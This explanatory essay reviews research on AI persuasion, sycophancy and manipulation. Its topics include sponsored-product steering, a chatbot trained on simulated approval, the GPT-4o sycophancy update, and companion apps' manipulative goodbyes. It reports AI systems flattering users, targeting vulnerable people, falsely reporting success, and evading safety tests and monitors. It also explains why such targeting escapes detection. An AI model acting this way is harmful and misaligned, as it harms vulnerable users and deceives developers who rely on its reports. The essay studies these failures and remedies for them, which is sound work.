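Tailored persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy theorists had failed because the evidence was not compelling or specific enough. They asked people about a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 Turbo present evidence against it in conversation. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent, so someone who rated it 80 out of 100 beforehand would typically end up at about 64. The effect lasted at least two months.

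In 2026, the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the article. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and that an error in merging code had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September still show a reduction of about 20 percent among 2,044 people. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments.

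Related research has applied the method to other beliefs. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, applied it to some of the oldest conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested it on 789 American adults in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that chatbots can counter such theories as they emerge, before people become deeply attached to them.

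The conversations were personal because the AI responded to each believer's own theory, but it is less clear that it needed to know anything else about them. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. One version of the AI tailored its information to the participant's claim, and another also appealed to the participant's values. Both reduced belief, with no significant difference between them. *Just the facts* varied the debunking conversations in eight ways, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. For this purpose, the most useful thing to know about a person seems to be which evidence she finds convincing, and she will usually volunteer that.

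The same ability can spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after hearing the case for the conspiracy. But instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting the theories, and a later correction could reverse the increase in belief. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. These safeguards concern what a model may say, so they would work whether or not it had personal data.

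### Steering people towards a sponsor's product

A company may care more about which shoes the office worker buys than about what she believes. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Among people using the search engine, 22.4 percent chose a sponsored book, hardly more than the 20 percent expected by chance. Among those using a chatbot that tried to persuade them, 61.2 percent chose one.

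Most people did not notice the steering, and labelling books as "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce it. When the chatbot was told to conceal its intent, fewer than 10 percent detected it. This is strong evidence against relying on labels, at least when people are choosing a free book and may not mind a slightly worse choice. The study compared a chatbot with a search engine, so it doesn't show whether learning a reader's tastes made the steering more effective.

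*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier research in which most of 23 leading models, after a gentle prompt from the company running the chatbot, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. It also tested short requests that users could make to protect themselves. The best one cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. As the title suggests, users can ask for a table, which presumably works because it puts the cheaper flight next to the sponsored one. But people need a reason to ask, and most of those choosing books did not realise that anyone was steering them.

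### Months of memory

A chatbot with a long memory could learn far more about the office worker than her age and politics, including which arguments she gave in to last winter and how she behaves when tired. Developers are already building systems to use such knowledge. *MERIT* (2026) presents a memory for persuasive chatbots that stores which strategies worked on a particular user and why, for use in conversations spread over several years.

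The evidence that knowing a person makes persuasion stronger comes mostly from simulations. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), language models tried to influence simulated clients and did significantly better when they had the client's full profile. A simulated client may be easier to understand than a person, because another program generates its replies from that profile. Simulations can also change the persuader's behaviour. In Google DeepMind's studies, the model used manipulative tactics more often in artificial dialogues than with real participants.

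The longest of these experiments on personalisation with real people, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), lasted five days. Its 992 participants asked a language model for advice every day. The model remembered earlier conversations with some participants, had survey answers from others, and had no personal information about the rest. Several changes in how people related to the AI came mainly from using it repeatedly, whether or not it was personalised. A company could therefore gain influence over its users just by getting them to come back, but five days is too short to show what a year of confiding in the AI would add.

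The best current estimate is that giving an AI basic facts about a person and their stated opinions makes it slightly more persuasive in a political conversation. It would be a mistake to apply that estimate to Lachman's nurse, because she has told the software where she is vulnerable, she is asking for its advice, and her employer profits from one of the answers. Researchers can't ethically recreate her situation without risking real harm to participants. They could instead give two groups the same walking coach for six months, let it remember past conversations with only one group, and compare how often each group follows its suggestions.

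## How training on user approval produces flattery and manipulation

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told a model to change people's minds. A model can also learn to influence people without being told to if its developers train it on users' approval. Approval is a proxy for the quality of an answer, and the model can increase it either by giving better answers or by getting people to approve of worse ones.

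### From a thumbs-up to a training signal

A chatbot starts as a model that has learned to predict text. Its developers then train it on people's judgements of its answers, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers to the same question, and the developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict which answer people will like better. The chatbot writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and each round of training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several scores, including ones for whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each score shapes how the finished model behaves.

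The judgements can come from paid annotators or from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Users' clicks cost the company nothing, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that user feedback is easier to exploit. A model can read everything a user has told it and adapt to that user, whereas it generally has no information about the annotator who will rate it and so can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

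Suppose the office worker tells her walking coach that she is tired and may skip her walks this week. The coach could suggest a shorter walk, or it could say that she has earned a rest and that few people push themselves as hard as she does. If she gives the second reply a thumbs-up, it will enter the training data as a good answer, regardless of its effect on her blood pressure.

### Changing the person who gives the rating

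A rating depends on both the answer and the rater's state of mind, which the conversation can change. A preference shift is a change in what someone wants or how they judge things. These shifts are common, and teachers and doctors often try to cause them. Training becomes dangerous when it rewards a system for shifting people's preferences in ways that make them easier to please.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical woman, Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so it ignores her instruction and supports her old habits. Alice ends up truly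 satisfied, although the outcome might have horrified her at the start.

Most training methods assume that a person has a single, fixed reward function, meaning a rule that scores what the system does. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, *R*<sub>θ</sub>, where θ stands for everything in the person's mind that affects her judgement, including her beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ. If she rates each action as it happens, a system that maximises her total ratings over *H* steps is maximising

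$$U = R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1) + R_{\theta_2}(s_2, a_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_H}(s_H, a_H)$$

Here *s* is the situation and *a* is the system's action at each step. Because θ can differ from one step to the next, the person judges each action as she is at that moment, after any changes the system has already caused.

In a simple example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone, which scores zero. Bob hates the first theory and scores it at –100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. Showing him theories for *H* steps therefore earns –100 + 100(*H* – 1), or 100(*H* – 2), which is more than zero from the third step onwards.

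Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose a person can be in one of two states of mind, and a certain action moves her permanently from the first to the second. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it could ever earn without it, every optimal strategy over a long enough period includes changing her. This is because the system loses reward only once, when it changes her, but collects the gain at every later step.

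The theorem describes the best possible strategy, so it doesn't show that a particular training run will find it. The theorem also applies to changes for the better, such as getting a reluctant walker to enjoy walking, and the formula doesn't show which changes are legitimate.

Developers might try to remove the incentive by making the system optimise only for the next step. That prevents slow forms of influence but not quick ones. A misleading headline gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that optimises only for the next step will choose it. A system with a longer horizon may not, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

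They could also change whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these five:

| Whose judgement the system tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores what she wanted before the system changed her |
| The person's at the start | Can hold her to preferences she has outgrown |
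| The person's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping her do better than that |
| That of every possible version of her, each of which must find the system at least as good as no system | May allow the system to do nothing at all |

Ordinary training on human feedback comes closest to the objective of satisfying the preferences a person ends up with, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including this one, and find that each either rewards influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people usually manage to help each other acceptably without settling which of a person's changing preferences should count.

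### A chatbot trained on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues tested whether a chatbot trained on user ratings learns manipulative strategies in practice. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with the best and worst ratings, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

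| Task | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Hearing that the booking had worked | To report success falsely or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky step, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | To leave out the dangers |
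| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

Before this training, the chatbot behaved well almost everywhere, except in some of its advice on risky steps. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. Training had similar effects on Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times as large.

In these runs, harmful replies could earn good ratings from every simulated user. This is unrealistic for the therapy-style conversations, since many people would prefer a difficult truth, so the researchers split those users into two groups. Users who were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot rewarded encouragement, while independent users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could give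 opposite replies to two users whose descriptions differed only in character traits. It also learned to target vulnerable users when their descriptions did not call them gullible, so it could identify them from other cues.

The researchers then had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful reply as good for the user, even when this required misreading her situation. Such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, in which case a developer who reads it to check for bad motives could be reassured by a model that is encouraging someone to take drugs.

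The experiment shows that a simple training method can find and exploit a weakness in the ratings. It can't show how common such vulnerabilities are among real users, because the researchers built them into the simulation. They also call their setup for the advice task unrealistic. Williams and colleagues cite some evidence from real people, a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who rated their answers to factual and coding questions.

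### Why it pays to target two percent

Suppose that honest replies please 60 percent of all users, and that manipulative replies please 90 percent of vulnerable users, who make up 2 percent of the total, but only 10 percent of everyone else.

| Strategy | Calculation | Users pleased |
|---|---|---|
| Be honest with everyone | 60% | 60% |
| Manipulate everyone | 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 10% | 11.6% |
| Manipulate only the vulnerable | 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 60% | 60.6% |

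Manipulating everyone scores poorly, so training would soon eliminate it. But a model that can tell users apart earns the highest score by manipulating only the vulnerable ones, even if it identifies them imperfectly. If a user is vulnerable with probability *p*, a manipulative reply pleases them with probability 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 – *p*). This exceeds 0.6 when *p* is above 0.625, so the model gains on average by manipulating any user above that threshold.

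The company would struggle to notice the targeting. If it compared the honest and targeting models on 10,000 rated conversations each, chance alone could easily produce a difference of one percentage point in either direction. It would need more than 100,000 conversations per model to reliably detect a gain of 0.6 points, and would then probably interpret the gain as an improvement. Two percent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would be 24 million people.

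Within the vulnerable group, approval rises from 60 to 90 percent, which about 30 ratings of each model would usually be enough to detect. But the company would have to know who belonged to the group and treat a sharp rise in approval as a possible warning.

### Fixes that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of fix. The first, mixing standard safety examples into the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up to 75 percent of the data.

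In the second, another language model vetoed harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer set of principles, and a five-point harm score. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned instead to ask users whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users would discover a false confirmation by the time they reached the airport, but those who lost interest in the trip might never suspect that the booking tool was broken.

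Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When only 2 percent of users in the therapy-style task were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved the scores without removing the behaviour, so a developer relying on these tests could have wrongly concluded that the fix worked.

### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI writes that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

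The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using memory and user feedback. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

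Before the release, the new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release checks did not include a test for it. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

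OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

This is the company's own early assessment, and it can't establish how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, because several changes were released together. The user trial's failure is easier to explain, because the trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the training had also used as a reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in such a trial.

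The sycophancy was also about as easy to spot as possible, because it was present for all users of the new version. A model that flattered only a small minority of users might have stayed in use much longer.

### What flattering advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models take the user's side and how this affects people. It looked at affirmation of the user's actions and self-image as well as agreement with what she says. If she writes that she thinks she did something wrong, a model can contradict her and still be sycophantic by replying that she did what was right for her.

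The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. Across the requests for advice and other material in the study, the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts whose writers were in the wrong according to the forum's readers, and the models took the writer's side in 51 percent of them. Reddit's readers are not the final authority on morals, but the finding held when the researchers used other people's judgements as the standard.

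In three experiments, participants got either a sycophantic reply or one that disapproved of what they had done. In the first two, they imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum. In the third, they spent eight turns talking to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The table shows how much higher or lower participants rated themselves, on a scale from 1 to 7, after sycophantic replies than after disapproving ones.

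| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | –1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | –1.03 |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | –0.49 |

Despite these effects, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality. After the live conversation, they also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13 percent more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Many called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair", although the models had only agreed with them. Neither a warm tone nor an AI label significantly changed how the replies affected participants' judgement, although they trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI.

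Participants' messages to the other person in the dispute provide some evidence beyond ratings. In an exploratory analysis of these messages, 50 percent of people who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who had received disapproving advice.

The experiments had no neutral comparison, so part of the difference could come from criticism making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues explain that neutral replies are hard to write because readers often take them as approval. In the live conversations, no outsider had judged who was at fault, and some participants may have been right that they had nothing to apologise for. Still, people preferred the advice that made them surer of themselves, and they would presumably have given it more thumbs-ups.

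### Disempowerment in real conversations

To find out what happens in ordinary use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during one week in December 2025. Claude models classified the conversations, so the researchers could look for patterns without reading people's private messages. They searched for disempowerment potential, meaning a risk that the conversation would leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really hers, or with actions that don't fit her values. Anthropic gives the rates of severe cases in its summary of the study:

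| Kind of distortion | Typical severe case | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms that a user is the target of a conspiracy | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | Claude calls a partner toxic and tells the user to leave | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | Claude scripts romantic messages that the user sends word for word | 1 in 6,000 |

A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily at the rate for beliefs. The averages also include many programming conversations, where the risk is small. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion.

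Claude usually distorted beliefs by emphatically confirming a suspicion that a user described, and the user then built a larger theory on the confirmation. Claude seldom invented something itself. As Anthropic stresses, many users sought these answers and gave up their judgement voluntarily, but a system trained to please people is likely to go along with them, and some of them were in no state to judge. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and disempowerment potential was more common when users seemed more vulnerable.

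Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation.

Approval fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against her own values on Claude's advice, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and regretting it. This is partly because regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, much like Bob, who likes conspiracy theories once he believes them.

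The people who click these buttons may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. So the researchers also tested whether a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies would favour disempowering ones. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and picked the answers that the model scored highest. This didn't substantially change the share of disempowering answers. Using the preference model therefore seems safer than relying on users' raw ratings, but it didn't protect people.

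Among the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Claude may have changed, or people may have become more willing to confide in it.

### Newer models

Sycophancy is still widespread. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which powered leading chat products in September 2026. Every model gave more considerations in support of the user than against. That would be reasonable if most users had good ideas, but all the models also tended to agree with and flatter users on the study's other measures. The study found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

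Anthropic reports that its models have become less sycophantic from one generation to the next. In a 2026 study of people who asked Claude for personal guidance, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the company found sycophantic behaviour in 9 percent of conversations. The rate was 25 percent for conversations about relationships and 38 percent for those about spirituality, so the overall rate is a poor guide to the risk for someone who asks whether to leave her husband.

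*The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that sycophancy became less common across three generations of Google's Gemini models but did more damage to accuracy when it occurred. Prompts that sought praise for the user had an average sycophancy score of 3.27, compared with 1.72 for unethical proposals. A model can therefore be fairly good at resisting requests that are obviously wrong but much worse at resisting requests for praise.

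### Which remedies work?

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes predicting, before release, how a recommender system would shift its users' preferences. Training then penalises the system for shifts outside a range that its designers consider safe. In simulations, systems trained with the penalty stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts. But if the designers define safe shifts by what people would have wanted without the system, the penalty will also discourage a coach from helping the office worker to enjoy walking. The predictions also require a model of how people choose, and there is no direct record of anyone's preferences to check that model against.

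Another approach is to ask for ratings after people know how the advice turned out. Waiting for real outcomes would take months, so *RLHS* (2025) shows raters a simulation of what would happen next. In three simulated consulting tasks and in experiments with people, this produced advice that served users better than training on immediate ratings did, while satisfaction stayed high. This is the most encouraging result among these remedies, and it fits Anthropic's finding that approval drops once people regret what they did. The method depends on predicting consequences correctly, which is easier for a purchase than for a decision to divorce. It would also do little for someone who remains grateful for a false belief she has adopted, unless the simulation shows her that it is false.

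Developers can also train or instruct a model to follow written principles. OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, so writing a principle down is not enough. The long set of principles that Williams and colleagues gave their filter did not clearly work better than a general instruction to look for harm. Guardrails around the finished model seem to help more. In *The Granularity Gap*, a simple guardrail reduced Gemini's average sycophancy score from 2.21 to 1.16, while another reduced it only to 1.42. The lower scores do not show whether the advice improved, because a model can also avoid flattery by being needlessly critical.

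These remedies might all miss a model that treats a few users differently, so separate tests for vulnerable users are needed. A developer could send the same request from two imaginary people, one of whom sounds lonely and dependent, and compare the replies. Some differences would be appropriate, since a person in crisis may need to hear about a helpline, but encouraging only the dependent user to stop taking her medication would not be. Williams and colleagues warn that such tests need to resemble the conversations used in training, or they may lack the cues that set off the behaviour. Outsiders rarely have access to those conversations, so the developer would have to run the most informative tests itself.

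These tests should supplement tests on ordinary users, because Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice can influence almost anyone. The company must also be willing to act on a bad result even when approval is rising. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when trials with users look good.

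## Emotional attachment and deceptive design in chatbots

A chatbot can play on people's feelings by flattering them, acting hurt when they leave, claiming to need them, or promising to keep their secrets. These tactics matter most in companion chatbots, which offer or sustain a simulated personal relationship. Replika and Character.AI are two of the best known, but people also become attached to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and many find comfort in the attachment.

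### When the interface is a conversation

A dark pattern is an interface or conversational design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. Websites usually do this through layout, such as a large button for accepting cookies and several steps for declining them. A chatbot can steer people with what it writes. If the office worker says goodnight to her walking coach, the chatbot can reply that it was hoping to hear about her day, whereas an ordinary app could only make the exit hard to find.

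Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the American civil liberties group the Center for Democracy & Technology, went through existing lists of dark patterns and picked out 37 that could apply to chatbots. Many have obvious counterparts in older products:

| Familiar design | Conversational version |
|---|---|
| A button that shames people for declining an offer | A reply implying that the user is neglecting the chatbot |
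| A feed that never ends | A teaser or another question at the end of an answer |
| A form that asks for more data than the service needs | A friendly follow-up question about the user's life |
| A misleading privacy notice | A promise to keep the user's secret |
| A virtual pet that needs feeding | A companion that claims to be lonely without her |

When the researchers told Meta's chatbot that they had a secret, it promised not to "tell a soul", although Meta contractors have described reading users' intimate chats. The design of conventional buttons also still matters. In ChatGPT's reminder to take a break, the option to keep chatting was a large black button, while the option to leave was small plain text reading "This was helpful".

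Joshi and colleagues looked for possible patterns and did not measure how common each one is. They found no evidence that companies time advertisements to users' vulnerable moments, and they had not seen a chatbot threaten to erase shared memories unless the user paid. Some of their examples are debatable. They fault ChatGPT and Claude for answering a question about furniture by asking about room size and budget, but a good shop assistant would ask the same things. Those questions become a problem if the company collects the answers for some other purpose.

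Designers choose every button on a website, but nobody writes each chatbot reply. A guilt-inducing message may come from the model's training, the instructions for a particular character, or a user who asked for a jealous boyfriend. Joshi and colleagues still hold companies responsible, because some products show these patterns much more than others, which suggests design choices matter.

Telling people that they are talking to a machine does little to solve the problem. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), Luria explains that nearly all users already know this but respond socially anyway. Karpas compares companions to the Tamagotchi, a toy from 1996 whose owners became devoted to a few pixels that needed feeding. A companion's plea, like an ordinary guilt trip, can work even when the user recognises it.

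### Patterns that exploit relationships

*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes seven design patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interests instead of their own. The patterns are baiting users into arguments, isolating them from other people, manufacturing intimacy, coaxing them to continue, soliciting care, validating them excessively, and making them doubt their own judgement.

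The examples come from interviews and diaries of people in romantic relationships with AI, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's test conversations with Character.AI. One user complained that arguments with her companion quickly used up the free messages, after which she had to pay. Another user's companion would suddenly beg her, in the middle of a cheerful chat, not to abandon it. She could generate a different reply, but this made her feel bad, as if she had ignored what the companion said.

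Manufactured intimacy often involves treating an ordinary remark as a brave confession and then praising the user for her trust. People normally become close by taking the risk of confiding in each other, so the chatbot imitates the closeness without the risk. Sometimes this has no plausible commercial motive. Claude once thanked its "human romantic partner" in an acknowledgements section it had added to an essay. The user took this as a declaration of love, and a relationship followed.

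This position paper helps show how a supportive sentence can turn into a harmful one, but it does not estimate how often that happens. Some of the business motives it describes are guesses, and a few of its examples would be harmless by themselves. An offer to listen, for example, can isolate a user when the chatbot adds that their family won't understand.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

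Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp studied users' goodbyes to AI companions in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) because a user who says goodbye has clearly stated that she wants to leave. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), between 11 and 20 percent of users said goodbye, depending on the data set. The figure rose above half on some apps after longer conversations.

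The researchers tested six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and then sent a farewell picked at random from a list. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two people independently judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The abstract calls these "real farewells", although the user's side of each conversation was simulated.

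PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies 59 percent of the time, Talkie 57 percent, Replika 31 percent, Character.AI 26.5 percent and Chai 13.5 percent. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave none. A companion app can therefore let users leave without manipulating them, but one app is weak evidence that a wellness mission is the reason. Advertising alone doesn't explain the differences, because PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads but had very different rates. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random, so some possessive replies may have been part of a role that users enjoy.

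Press reports put the overall rate at either 37 or 43 percent. In the latest version of the paper, 37.4 percent is the average for the five apps that used these tactics, or 374 of 1,000 replies. Including Flourish would lower it to 31 percent. That version gives no overall rate of 43 percent, but 43 percent is the average for the four apps with the highest rates, which excludes Chai and Flourish. The figure may also come from an earlier draft, since the paper's closing discussion still describes the rate as "nearly half", which doesn't match its results. Both figures cover only replies to users who said goodbye, not all conversations, and most users leave without saying goodbye.

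The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random, and participants could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short farewell exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

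| Reply to the goodbye | Share of replies in the five apps | Average time people stayed | Negative reactions among those who wrote back | Intention to quit, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | – | 46 |
| Hints at "one more thing" | 6% | 98 seconds | 4% | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 5% | 63 seconds | 33% | 74 |
| Presses for an answer | 7% | 55 seconds | 11% | 60 |
| Suggests it is too soon to leave | 13% | 43 seconds | 6% | 48 |
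| Claims to need the user | 8% | 42 seconds | 21% | 70 |

A sixth tactic, carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye, made up about 1 percent of replies, and the experiments did not test it. The first column counts all replies from the five apps. Joshi and colleagues cite 21 percent for replies that imply neglect, but that is the share among manipulative replies only.

The often-quoted claim that manipulation increases engagement up to 14 times refers to the number of messages people sent after the "one more thing" reply. They sent an average of 3.6 messages after it, compared with 0.23 after a neutral goodbye. The increase is real, but the baseline is close to zero, and people stayed less than a minute and a half longer. The reply also practically requires an answer, because people have to write back to find out what the "one more thing" is.

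Few people seem to have stayed because they were enjoying themselves. Curiosity helped explain why they answered the hint, and anger helped explain the extra messages after the other replies, but enjoyment explained neither. These explanations are less certain than the effect, because the researchers assigned the replies at random but asked about feelings only afterwards. Among 250 people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 percent were polite about it, including one who reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

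In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it doesn't require an established relationship. Guilt played no detectable role among people who had just met Jessie, but it might affect someone who has confided in a companion for two years.

The most effective tactic, hinting at something more, was also the least likely to drive users away. Clingy or restraining replies made people much more inclined to quit, but these hints did not, so customers may not punish companies for using them. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. Yet participants in his study rated it as significantly more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, so they apparently noticed something but didn't hold it against the app. In a talk about the research, De Freitas (2026) adds that curiosity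 draws people in less easily when they perceive an intent to manipulate, so teaching people to recognise the tactic may help a little.

### Do companions make people less lonely?

Users of companion chatbots tend to be lonely, but this doesn't show that the chatbots cause loneliness, because lonely people have more reason to try one. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites a study of students who used chatbots built on GPT-3. About 90 percent of these students were lonely, a far higher share than in comparable student groups.

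Short-term experiments are fairly encouraging. Earlier research by De Freitas and his colleagues found that AI companions made people feel less lonely, and the review attributes much of this relief to feeling heard. Even brief relief is a real benefit, but someone can feel better after every conversation and still be just as lonely at the end of the year. Longer studies are needed to show whether companions reduce loneliness over time.

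*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change or whether something else did, such as holidays or the season.

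The finding that attracted most concern was that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with others. This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. The analysis controlled for how lonely they were at the start, but not for later events in their lives. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone lonelier and led them to talk to ChatGPT more.

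The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more informative, and they don't fit the idea that warmth increases dependence. People with the engaging voice were less dependent and less lonely than people with text. Those who discussed personal topics were lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. All these differences were tiny, and the advantages of voice disappeared with very heavy use. The analysis also adjusts for time spent, which the assignment affected, since people used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4. Adjusting for a result of the treatment can distort the comparison, so these figures are not pure randomised effects.

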